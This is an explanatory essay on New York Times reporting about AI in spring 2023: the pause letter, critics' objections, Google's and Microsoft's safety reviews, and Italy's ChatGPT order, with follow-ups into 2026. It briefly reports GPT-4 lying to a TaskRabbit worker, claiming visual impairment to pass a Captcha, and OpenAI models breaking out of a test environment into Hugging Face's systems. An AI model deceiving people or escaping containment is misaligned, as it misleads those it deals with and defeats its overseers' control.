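# The New York Times on AI in April 2023, after the Pause Letter

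## The pause letter and the state of AI in spring 2023

In an open letter on 29 March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers, executives and other public figures asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The pause letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The New York Times (the Times) reported it the same day. Over the following month, the Times returned to the questions behind the letter, including how companies weighed safety against speed and what governments could do after Italy banned ChatGPT over alleged privacy violations.

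### From ChatGPT to the letter

Most readers had encountered the technology only recently. In November 2022, the San Francisco company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that lets people converse with a large language model. A large language model is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write and answer questions. At first ChatGPT seemed "little more than a toy", Mathew Ingram wrote in the Columbia Journalism Review's *ChatGPT, artificial intelligence, and the news* (2023).

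In February 2023 Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. Some of the chatbot's answers were unsettling enough to make headlines, including those it gave the Times columnist Kevin Roose in a two-hour conversation (Smithsonian Magazine, *Google launches AI chatbot*). OpenAI then announced GPT-4, a more powerful model, two weeks before the letter (Kelly, 2023, *Elon Musk and other tech leaders call for pause*, CNN). Google released its own chatbot, Bard, on 21 March to a limited number of people in the United States and Britain.

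Around this time OpenAI also began to connect ChatGPT to other software. Its plugins would let the model browse the web, run code and work with programs such as Gmail. About a week later its rival Anthropic gave its model access to Zapier, a service that connects to more than 5,000 apps. AutoGPT, which set a model to pursue a goal over many steps, took the idea further in April. *AI Safety Newsletter #1*, from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, says OpenAI's decision probably pushed Anthropic into its own, citing the timing but no inside account. Polls collected in the newsletter suggest that the public was already uneasy. In a YouGov poll, 46% of Americans said they were concerned that AI would end the human race, and 55% of respondents in a Monmouth University poll wanted a federal agency to regulate AI roughly as the Food and Drug Administration regulates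 medicines.

### What the signatories asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4". The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange it quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors, so that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue, and existing products could stay on the market. For the longer term, the letter called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to identify synthetic media, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research.

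The signatories argued that AI systems were becoming competitive with people at general tasks, and that laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build stronger ones even though nobody, including the developers, could reliably predict or control them. They asked four questions, about propaganda, the automation of jobs, machine minds that might replace people, and the loss of control of civilisation, and held that "unelected tech leaders" should not answer them. OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced projects to agree to limit the growth of computing power, and the signatories replied that "that point is now."

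Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. The other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign, according to its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Bengio, who founded the Quebec AI institute Mila, also signed, as Mila announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). So did Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The leading laboratories would have had to do the pausing, but few people there signed the letter, as the Times pointed out later that spring in *A.I. Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*.

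Musk's name drew attention and some suspicion. CJR reported that his foundation had provided more than 80% of the institute's operating budget, and PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* put the foundation's 2021 gift at about $4.2 million. Musk had helped found OpenAI, left it on bad terms, and was reportedly gathering servers to build a language model at Twitter. As a late entrant, he would have benefited from a halt at OpenAI, which is a reason to discount his signature but not Bengio's.

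The letter had more than 1,000 signatures in the first reports, more than 2,000 by 31 March, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, and more than 20,000 by 13 April, according to CJR. The Future of Life Institute's own page eventually showed 31,810. Some early signatures were fake, including those of Xi Jinping, the president of China, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. The institute said that someone had shared the letter on social media before its planned release and that people had then maliciously added names. It tightened its checks and vouched for the signatories at the top of the list. The total therefore indicates how widely the letter spread, but it is a poor measure of what AI researchers as a group believed.

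### The first report in the Times

The Times put the story online on the day of the letter's release. *Elon Musk and Others Call for Pause on A.I.* (Metz and Schmidt, 2023) led with Musk and the warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". The first published version was short, and much of it was quoted from the letter.

About an hour later the reporters had added an interview with Gary Marcus, an entrepreneur and academic who had signed, an explanation of how language models work, and the results of tests that outside researchers had run on GPT-4 at OpenAI's request. The tests were the most concrete evidence in the piece. The researchers had coaxed the model into suggesting how to buy illegal firearms online. They also found that it could hire a person through TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, to get past a Captcha, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the person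 asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it was visually impaired. Metz and Schmidt wrote that OpenAI had since changed GPT-4 so that it no longer did these things, but they gave no source for this.

The reporters carefully distinguished signatories who feared that AI could destroy humanity from those who, like Marcus, worried more about disinformation and about people relying on chatbots for medical advice. Neither of these two versions quoted anyone who rejected the letter; the nearest to criticism was Marcus's remark that it was "not perfect". The Times changed the article seven times in all, and these versions cover only about its first hour. The word "race" also has two meanings in the article. The signatories used it for a danger, while the reporters, in their own voice, used it for a business contest, "a race that could determine the next leaders of the tech industry".

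### Two objections and the institute's answers

Within days, critics argued that nobody could enforce a pause. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, wrote in Wired that the research was already going on around the world and that "no magic button" would stop the dangerous kind while sparing the safe kind, as CJR reported. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Luccioni's colleague Margaret Mitchell said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4.

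The most detailed version came from AI Snake Oil, the newsletter of Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton. *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* argued that the pause letter treated AI like nuclear weapons or human cloning, which are expensive and hard to copy. Language models were far cheaper, and the know-how was widespread. A compressed four-gigabyte model in the same class as OpenAI's earlier GPT-3 already ran on a 2020 MacBook Air. It also argued that new abilities now came mainly from connecting models to tools and apps, rather than from making models larger.

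The Future of Life Institute answered that its request was modest, since the pause would cover only the largest training runs, by a small number of companies. It said regulators could define those runs by the amount of computation they used. It also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, and that the laboratories might even welcome a pause, because a joint commitment would ease the pressure on each to keep up with the others. The institute cited as a precedent the scientists who halted experiments with recombinant DNA in the 1970s until they had agreed on rules at a conference in Asilomar, California.

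This meets part of the objection. Nobody had proposed to stop the model on the MacBook, so the ease of copying it does not show that a pause on the largest runs would fail. But the institute's answers included no numerical threshold and no inspector, and an inspector would have needed the tracking of computing power that the signatories were still asking for. The precedent is also weaker than it looks, because the biologists were restraining their own experiments, whereas in 2023 the decision lay with competing companies. Two days after the letter's release, Mollman (2023) reported in *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, would not commit to a pause. And if Narayanan's newsletter was right about tools and apps, a cap on training would have left much of the new risk in place.

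The other objection was that the letter fed hype and distracted from harm AI was already doing. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, had co-written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper on the risks of large language models that the letter cited. Bender said the letter misrepresented this research and was "dripping with #Aihype". On 31 March Bender and three co-authors, including Mitchell, responded in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They placed responsibility with the people and corporations who deploy automated systems, and asked regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

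AI Snake Oil matched each of the letter's questions with a problem that already existed. It answered the question about floods of deliberate propaganda by pointing to careless reliance on chatbots. The technology site CNET, for example, had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial articles and later found errors in 41 of them. On the end of all jobs, it pointed to artists whose work companies had used without payment, and to workers who earned less than two dollars an hour filtering toxic text for ChatGPT. On the loss of control of civilisation, it pointed to ordinary security holes through which hackers could reach personal data. It called the letter "criti-hype", criticism that repeats a company's inflated account of its own product and so helps to sell it.

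The institute replied that present harms were also "deeply concerning" and that the two sets of risks were "not mutually exclusive". It said it had supported the European Union's AI Act and other measures against discrimination and misinformation. It conceded that it might be wrong in expecting AI to match people at almost any task, but pointed out that some of the danger had already been documented. In 2022, for example, researchers had shown that a drug-design model could generate novel biochemical weapons.

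The two sides were closer on policy than their tone suggests, and much of their disagreement was about priorities. Bender and her co-authors said they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, and had proposed them in 2021. But they complained, in words quoted by Fox Business, that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations. Neither the newsletter's writers nor the institute offered figures on the empirical claim that talk of distant risks takes resources away from work on present ones.

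### Framing, and what each kind of journalism may claim

Journalists choose what to make central in every news story. This choice, called framing, suggests to readers what the problem is and who is responsible.

The Times covered the release of Bard, for example, in more than one way on the same day. *What Google Bard Can Do (and What It Can't)* (The New York Times, 2023) was a product story that told readers what to expect if they tried the chatbot. It reported that Bard would write blog posts, cited a blog adorned with cartoon cats as its source on American history, and declined to recommend websites about cancer research. The headline of Grant and Metz (2023), *Google Releases Bard, Its Competitor in the Race to Create A.I. Chatbots*, presented the launch as a move in a race between companies. A safety story about the same launch would start with whether Google had good grounds to release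 Bard at all, and would need something like the internal review that the Times reported on in April. All three stories could be accurate and still present Google's caution differently, as a feature for the user, as lost ground in the race, or as a sign that the company knew of a problem.

How far a sentence can be relied on as evidence also depends on where it appears. Reporters on the news pages are expected to establish facts and attribute judgements to others, although the line about the next leaders of the tech industry shows that unattributed judgements still appear. Columnists and outside contributors may argue a case. The Times describes its opinion section as a place where staff columnists and guests from business, politics and other fields contribute to public debate, so a guest essay there is evidence of what its author thinks, not of what the paper has found.

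Podcasts are looser still. The hosts of *Hard Fork*, the Times's technology podcast, discuss the week's news and give their opinions. The description of the episode *Bard Fork + How to Talk So Chatbots Will Listen* (2023) includes the speculation that Bard "could prove to be more consequential than any large language model to date". A news reporter would have had to attribute that view to a source. Roose's long conversation with Bing's chatbot was instead a columnist's first-hand test. It is good evidence that the chatbot could produce such answers, but not of how often it did.

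### The Times as an interested party

The New York Times' *Complaint* (2023) states that the paper "reached out" to OpenAI and Microsoft in April 2023, while it was covering both companies, to raise concerns about intellectual property and seek a settlement that would include payment and technical safeguards. The wording leaves open whether this was the first contact. The Times sued both companies for copyright infringement on 27 December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to build their models.

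Other publishers were asking similar questions that spring about how far AI companies had trained on their work and who should pay for it, as CJR noted at the time. It is hard to say how such an interest would affect coverage, because a company hoping to sell a licence has a reason to stay on good terms with the buyer, while one preparing for a dispute has a reason to dwell on the buyer's faults. Nothing in the complaint suggests that the negotiators influenced the newsroom, and in April 2023 there was no lawsuit for reporters to disclose. They disclose it now, but OpenAI complains in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that the Times puts these notices in the middle of its stories, where they serve as a platform for its legal arguments.

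On 4 September 2026, all three parties asked the judge, Sidney Stein, to rule without a trial, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). In *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, Rijo (2026) reported on 2 November that they were still waiting for a decision on whether copyright law's fair use rule covers the training.

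## Company insiders and internal documents: Google, Microsoft and the race

Nine days after the pause letter, the Times published Grant and Weise's *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution* (2023), which drew on 15 current and former employees and on internal documents. The reporters concluded that ChatGPT's success had made Google and Microsoft more willing to take risks with the ethical guidelines they had set up over the years.

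### An email and a recording

The bluntest document is a March 2023 email from Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft, which The Times saw. Schillace called it an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment to worry "about things that can be fixed later". He wrote that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run, and that sometimes it is only a few weeks ahead. Microsoft had already released its Bing chatbot in February, so the email shows how one executive saw the race once it had begun, but cannot explain the decision to launch. It is also unclear which "things" Schillace meant. A chatbot that invents medical advice can hurt someone before engineers fix it, while a slow page can't.

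After ChatGPT came out, Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, met research and safety executives on the company's Advanced Technology Review Council. Jen Gennai, who directed Google's Responsible Innovation group, attended and later described the meeting to her staff. The Times reviewed a recording of her description. According to Gennai, Walker said "This is the company priority", asked for concerns, and added "Let's get in line." She also said that he had told the executives to fast-track AI projects, and that some of them had answered that they would maintain safety standards. Because the recording is of Gennai's account and not of the meeting, it is good evidence of what she told her staff but weaker evidence of Walker's exact words.

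Google had been more cautious about its products in 2020, when it announced a similar chatbot, Meena, but held it back as too risky, according to three people with knowledge of the process. But that same year, Google blocked Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, who led its ethical AI research, from publishing a paper on the risks of large language models, and then pushed both of them out.

### The review of Bard

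In March, two members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation of Bard. They believed the chatbot was not ready, despite its safeguards, and recommended that Google block the launch. Gennai removed the recommendation from the document and played down the severity of the risks. Google then launched Bard. Grant and Weise attributed their account of the evaluation and the changes to two people familiar with the process, and did not say they had seen either version of the document.

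Gennai replied by email that Bard was an experiment, so the reviewers were not supposed to advise on whether to proceed. She said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions" and lengthened the list of risks. Google said it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of these debates, and Gennai said further training, guardrails and disclaimers had made the chatbot safer.

These accounts conflict less than they first appear to. Gennai defended removing the recommendation rather than denying it, and an editor can lengthen a list of risks while rating each one as less serious. The remaining dispute is about severity, which comparing the two versions would settle. Her defence also raises a problem, because if reviewers may not advise against a launch once the company calls it an experiment, managers can limit a safety review by choosing that label. But if Google did restrict the launch because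 of the objections, the reviewers had some influence even though they lost the main argument.

### Microsoft's ethics team

The warnings at Microsoft came earlier, in about May 2022, when ethicists and other employees wrote that the technology behind a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation, weaken critical thinking and "erode the factual foundation of modern society".

An office under Natasha Crampton had developed Microsoft's rules for responsible AI, but five current and former employees said the company did not enforce them consistently. Three people said ethics experts working on the Bing chatbot could not get answers about the data OpenAI had used to build its systems. Another team, Ethics and Society, trained and advised product leaders. In October 2022 Microsoft moved most of the team to other groups, and the few who remained joined daily meetings with the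 staff building the chatbot. In December an AI executive, John Montgomery, assured them their work was vital. After the chatbot launched, they recorded further concerns, including that users might depend on it too heavily or take it for a person. Microsoft laid them off in mid-March.

Crampton answered that experts from across Microsoft had worked on Bing, that key people had access to the training data, and that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics. She also said the company had made the chatbot more accurate by linking it to search results. None of this contradicts what the employees said. The key people may not have included the ethics experts, and the number of ethics staff does not show whether any of them could delay a product.

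The case that Microsoft chose speed because of the race is weaker than the case against Google. Grant and Weise did not describe any Microsoft manager striking out a formal recommendation against release. The timing also weakens their explanation. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, decided in the summer of 2022 that the technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt it. The ethicists' first warnings and the break-up of their team also came before ChatGPT's release that November. Microsoft may have been trying to get ahead of Google, but it could not yet have been reacting to ChatGPT's success.

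### The threat to Google's search business

On 16 April, Grant's *Google Devising Radical Search Changes to Beat Back A.I. Rivals* (2023) opened with the news that Samsung was considering replacing Google with Bing as the default search engine on its devices. Internal messages described Google's reaction as "panic". The Samsung contract brought in an estimated $3 billion a year, about 2% of the $162 billion that Grant gave as the value of the search business in 2022. Samsung's decision mattered partly because Apple might also switch. Apple's similar contract, due for renewal in 2023, accounted for a further $20 billion, or about 12%.

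Google's answer was a completely new search engine and a set of AI features for the existing one, under the name Project Magi. According to the planning document, there would be a release in May to at most one million people, all in the United States, with more features in the autumn and 30 million users by the end of the year. Google and Samsung were still negotiating, and Samsung could still decide to stay. Google's staff assumed that Microsoft's AI was the main reason for Samsung's interest, but Grant noted that this was unclear. Lara Levin, a Google spokesperson, said that "not every brainstorm deck or product idea leads to a launch".

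Little of the article is about safety. Grant mentioned that Google had held off from fully adopting AI in search because it tended to produce false and biased statements, but did not ask whether Magi had solved the problem. Grant also gave this caution, which the Bard reviewers had tried to defend, as part of the reason Google had to catch up.

On the day the article appeared, Sundar Pichai told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that he wanted to avoid a race in which people "get caught up in who's first" and lose sight of the dangers. Gordon (2023), in *Google engineers went into a 'panic'*, compared his statement with the internal messages and suggested that Google might be more worried about competition than its leaders admitted.

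In May, Samsung suspended its review and kept Google, according to a Wall Street Journal report that The Korea Times (2023) carried via Reuters. Tom's Guide's *Samsung Galaxy phones won't go all in on Bing after all* noted that one reason was how the market might see the switch. According to SamMobile's summary of a later Journal report, another obstacle was that Samsung had wanted to make it easier for users to change the default, and Google objected that this would breach their agreement. The contract therefore gave Google some protection regardless of how good its AI was.

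Google largely kept to its plans. On 10 May it announced AI results in search for people in the United States who joined a waiting list. Liedtke (2023) reported in *Google is putting A.I. into its dominant search engine* that Google would label the results as experimental and block answers to sensitive questions about health and money, and that it gave no date for a general release. On the same day, Google opened Bard to everyone in more than 180 countries. It was much more cautious with search, its main source of revenue, than with Bard, which its own reviewers had wanted to stop.

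### Bloomberg's account of Bard

On 19 April Bloomberg published *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), an investigation based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. Like the Times, it reported that Gennai had overruled a risk evaluation from her team. This is weaker confirmation than it appears, because Bloomberg attributed the claim to unnamed people familiar with the matter, who may have been the same people who spoke to the Times. Mitchell and El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a researcher who had left Google in protest at its handling of critical research, spoke on the record in both articles. Bloomberg's sources had also had twelve days to read the Times article.

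Gennai's new statement is better evidence. She confirmed that her team had evaluated Bard, and said that she had added to the list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business. By her account, those leaders, rather than Gennai, decided to go ahead with a limited experimental launch. Her statement does not show whether they knew that two reviewers had advised against it.

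Bloomberg also had evidence that did not depend on the Times. Screenshots showed comments from employees who had tested Bard before its launch. One employee called it "a pathological liar", another wrote that its instructions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third wrote that its scuba diving advice could cause serious injury or death. In February an employee posted the message "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Bloomberg also described a December meeting at which Gennai discussed the scores that Google used to judge whether a product was ready. Child safety still had to reach 100%, but for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, 80 or 85% might be enough. The Times had reported pressure to move faster, and Bloomberg's account of the meeting shows a manager considering a lower standard to do so.

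Bloomberg's investigation did not examine Microsoft's ethics teams, so the Microsoft half of the Times investigation gains nothing from it.

### Klein's argument for government action

Ezra Klein, an opinion columnist at the Times, had discussed AI on *Hard Fork* on 7 April. In *The Surprising Thing A.I. Engineers Will Tell You if You Let Them* (Klein, 2023), published on 16 April, he reported that people in the industry were "desperate to be regulated, even if it slows them down". He argued that competition forces companies to hurry and cut corners, and that no company can slow to a safe pace alone without risking irrelevance, so government must slow all of them.

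A simple example with two companies, A and B, shows why the second step matters. Each company can be careful or rush. The payoffs below are invented, and each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Company B is careful, Company A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by being careful. If B rushes, A gets 1 by rushing and 0 by being careful. A does better by rushing in both cases, and so does B. They end up with 1 each, although both would get 3 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose a government imposes a fine of 2 on any company that rushes. If its rival is careful, a company then gets 2 by rushing and 3 by being careful. If its rival rushes, it gets −1 by rushing and 0 by being careful. Both companies choose to be careful, and neither pays the fine.

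The result depends on the invented payoff of 4. If a faulty launch does enough damage, rushing past a careful rival might bring only 2. Each company would then do best by copying the other, and two careful companies could stay careful without a fine if each trusted the other to do the same. In 2023, an error in Google's first demonstration of Bard wiped $100 billion from the company's market value, Gordon reported, though the shares later recovered. Schillace evidently thought delay would do more damage than haste. Samsung's decision suggests that Microsoft's lead of about six weeks hurt Google less than its staff had feared, but Google had also hurried, so we can't tell how much it would have lost by moving slowly.

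Klein's evidence for the first two steps is thin. He did not name the people he talked to, or say how many there were or whether any could set a release date. People who worry about AI are more likely to seek out a columnist who writes about its risks. And a company may ask for rules because it can afford to comply with them when a smaller rival cannot. Klein saw part of this difficulty, since he urged governments to act before companies "get addicted to profits and start beating back regulators". He also thought that China's strict draft rules weakened the case for a national race.

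Klein wanted companies to spend more on interpretability, the attempt to understand how a model arrives at its output. He also asked for stronger security against theft, public institutions to test models, legal liability for the companies that build them, and limits on chatbots designed to seem human. Later that year, he told 80,000 Hours in an interview that a demand to slow down was not "a strong or winning political position", and that governments should instead require companies to meet a standard before release. He doubted that auditors understood the models well enough to audit them. To explain liability, he imagined a court finding emails in which OpenAI's staff warned that a model was not ready and its leaders replied that they had to beat Google to market. If companies were liable, internal documents like those the Times and Bloomberg had obtained could become evidence in a lawsuit.

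### The same argument in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of companies building the most advanced models made Klein's argument under their own names in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 when Willison (2026) described it a few days later. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the United States government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace" the automation of AI development.

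The signatories wanted a way to slow AI development, but were not asking anyone to use it yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter followed OpenAI's disclosure that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the signatories cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no laboratory could slow down alone. The letter avoids one weakness of Klein's column because its signatories are named and anyone can check who they are. It may still reflect company interests, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had helped to shape the wording.

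Amodei went further in the autumn, although he rejected the original pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) he argued that stopping in 2023 "made little sense" because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He thought that by 2026 researchers could learn a great deal, and that AI had begun to speed up its own development. His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but it outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the laboratories, and limits on how fast AI can be used to improve AI. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that these limits included a 60-to-90-day wait before a new model could help develop the next, and that Amodei also wanted government to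 have the power to block training or releases.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but the makers of many small custom models cannot. Safety advocates answer that small models carry risks too, particularly when anyone can download and alter them. Since Amodei's outline concerns the most advanced AI, the strength of the objection depends on which models a law would cover. Sacks did not dismiss the danger entirely. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that in September he had told the laboratories to slow down without asking for anything in return, and had preferred product liability, which was also on Klein's list, to government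 approval.

The suspicion extended beyond opponents of regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition made the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and questioned whether the industry should police itself. None of this refutes the prisoner's dilemma, because a company can describe its situation correctly and still propose the remedy that suits it best.

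Anthropic's conduct is a small test of the claim that nobody can slow down alone. Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed training its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule. Such a delay is easier for a leader than for a company that is behind, and six weeks may be far short of a safe pace. State lawmakers had also proposed, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), that the laboratories agree among themselves on a framework for pacing. With the payoffs in the table, such an agreement would collapse unless there were a penalty for breaking it. It could hold if companies gained less by rushing and could check on one another, which is the job Amodei gives to the evaluators inside the laboratories. By early December, VandeHei and Allen wrote, the calls had produced "no new laws, no real enforcement".

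### How common the dissent was, and what harm followed

In April 2023, nobody outside Google or Microsoft could tell how many employees agreed with the critics. Emails, screenshots and edited reviews can show what particular people said and what their managers decided, but not how typical those people were. Reporters could hardly have learned of the Bard evaluation in any other way. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message calling Bard "worse than useless", and Bloomberg reported that many of them agreed but did not say how many. Some at Google thought that the company had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors. Others wanted to release new technology early because public feedback would improve it. People with a grievance have more reason to call a reporter than people who are content, so 15 or 18 sources cannot show what the staff as a whole thought.

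The documents also don't show whether the products did the harm that the reviewers feared. Bard's advice on landing a plane came from tests before the launch, and Google said it had added guardrails by the time the public could use the chatbot. Neither investigation identified anyone injured by Bard's answers. The Microsoft ethicists feared that chatbots would degrade critical thinking among millions of users over several years. Researchers would need to study those users to test that prediction, because internal emails from 2022 are not enough.

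## Government action: Italy's ban and China's draft rules

On 31 March 2023, two days after the pause letter, Italy's data protection authority announced that it had ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI switched ChatGPT off there the same evening. On 11 April, China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI, software that produces text, images or other content on request. The Times covered both actions, and its reporting on them is easier to check than its accounts of what happened inside Google and Microsoft because the regulators published the order and the draft rules.

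### The Italian order

The Italian authority, the Garante, acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. It opened its inquiry after press reports that a fault on 20 March had shown some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats. OpenAI confirmed that the fault could also have exposed names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of subscribers' credit cards, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024).

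The Garante objected to more than the breach. In its press release, *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* (2023), it said that OpenAI gave no information to the people whose data it collected and appeared to have no legal basis for collecting data on a massive scale to train its models. ChatGPT also gave false information about people, which counts as processing inaccurate personal data. And OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms excluded young children. The company had 20 days to report what it had done to comply, or it could face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover.

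The New York Times' *ChatGPT Is Banned in Italy Over Privacy Concerns* (2023) correctly reported the deadline, the maximum fine and the breach. It mentioned only two other grounds, the missing age check and the unlawful collection of personal data "from users". It omitted the complaint about accuracy and made the complaint about training look narrower than it was. OpenAI had taken much of its training data from the public internet, so the Garante was also objecting on behalf of people who had never used ChatGPT. A reader of the Times could have concluded that avoiding the chatbot was enough to protect their privacy.

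"Banned" was fair shorthand for what the Garante did to ChatGPT. The sociologist Antonio Casilli pointed out that it had ordered only a "provisional limitation" of data processing, and that OpenAI had switched off the service itself. Casilli (2023), in *ChatGPT banned over data privacy*, argued that the company still had 20 days to address the problems, and suspected a bid for public sympathy. But the limitation took effect immediately, and the 20 days were for reporting on compliance. OpenAI could hardly have run a chatbot in Italy without processing its users' account details. OpenAI later said the Garante had "ordered us to stop offering ChatGPT in Italy", in a statement that appeared in ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. Casilli also noted, more convincingly, that the Garante is independent of the Italian government, a distinction that both Sam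 Altman and the Times missed.

### How the story changed

The Times changed the article five times. A syndicated copy, The Irish Times' *ChatGPT temporarily banned in Italy over privacy concerns*, preserves an earlier wording, which described the ban as the first known case of "a Western government" blocking the chatbot over privacy. In the later text, the Times called it the first known block "by a government order" anywhere, and said people in China, North Korea, Russia and Iran had no access because OpenAI had decided not to offer the service there. The Times gave no source for this. The revision matters because it attributed the lack of access to an American company, when readers of the earlier version might have blamed those countries' governments.

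The revision also added a reply from OpenAI, which had at first declined to comment. Neither version quoted an independent lawyer, although one was already criticising the order. Wery (2023), in *ChatGPT interdit en Italie*, called the order thinly reasoned and rushed, and thought it missed the fundamental questions about AI and privacy law. Both versions ended with ChatGPT's assurance to an Italian user that "There should be no concerns." This has no value as evidence, since the model had no information about the order.

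Both versions also mentioned the pause letter. The Garante had not relied on it, and none of its grounds concerned the dangers of more powerful models. The signatories would have halted training but left existing products alone. The Garante's order did nearly the opposite, taking an existing product off the Italian market but leaving OpenAI free to train a stronger one, as long as it did not use the data of people in Italy. The Times could reasonably mention both as signs of new "policy challenges" in the same week, but a reader could easily have mistaken the order for a government's first response to the letter.

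### From the April conditions to the court in Rome

On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met a list of conditions, most of them by the end of the month. The Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023), a statement from the following day, lists them. OpenAI had to explain publicly how it used personal data, including the data of people who did not use ChatGPT. Its legal basis for training on users' data could no longer be its contract with them, and had to be either their consent or "legitimate interest", which lets a company process data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned. OpenAI also had to give people a way to object to the use of their data and to have false statements about them corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. The Garante also demanded an age gate, a later system to verify ages, and an information campaign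 in the Italian media.

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. OpenAI said it had "addressed or clarified the issues" (Chan, 2023, *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators' privacy demands*). Its letter to the Garante that day, which the regulator later summarised, was less complete than this suggests. OpenAI chose legitimate interest as its legal basis and gave users a form to opt out of training. It reported only that its research on correcting false statements was continuing, and it offered a form and an email address for correction requests. The Garante had asked for an age gate that would turn away anyone who gave an age under 18, but OpenAI's admitted users aged 13 to 17 if they declared that a parent had consented.

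On 15 May OpenAI began the information campaign with notices in two newspapers, one of which also ran an interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not agreed the campaign with it first. In November 2024 the Garante fined the company €15 million and ordered a new six-month campaign. According to its English press release, Garante (2024), it found that OpenAI had not notified it of the breach, had trained ChatGPT without first identifying a proper legal basis, and had failed on transparency and age checks. OpenAI replied that the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period, which would put that revenue at a little over €750,000.

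On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court of first instance in Rome, annulled the fine on jurisdictional grounds. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop" rule, a company deals chiefly with the privacy authority of the member state where it has its main or only European base. OpenAI had no such base when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act. In February 2024 the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's European base. The judge held that the Garante should then have passed the unfinished case to Ireland, and rejected the Garante's argument that it kept jurisdiction over violations that were already complete. The judge did not examine OpenAI's nine other grounds of appeal, so the court did not decide whether OpenAI broke the law.

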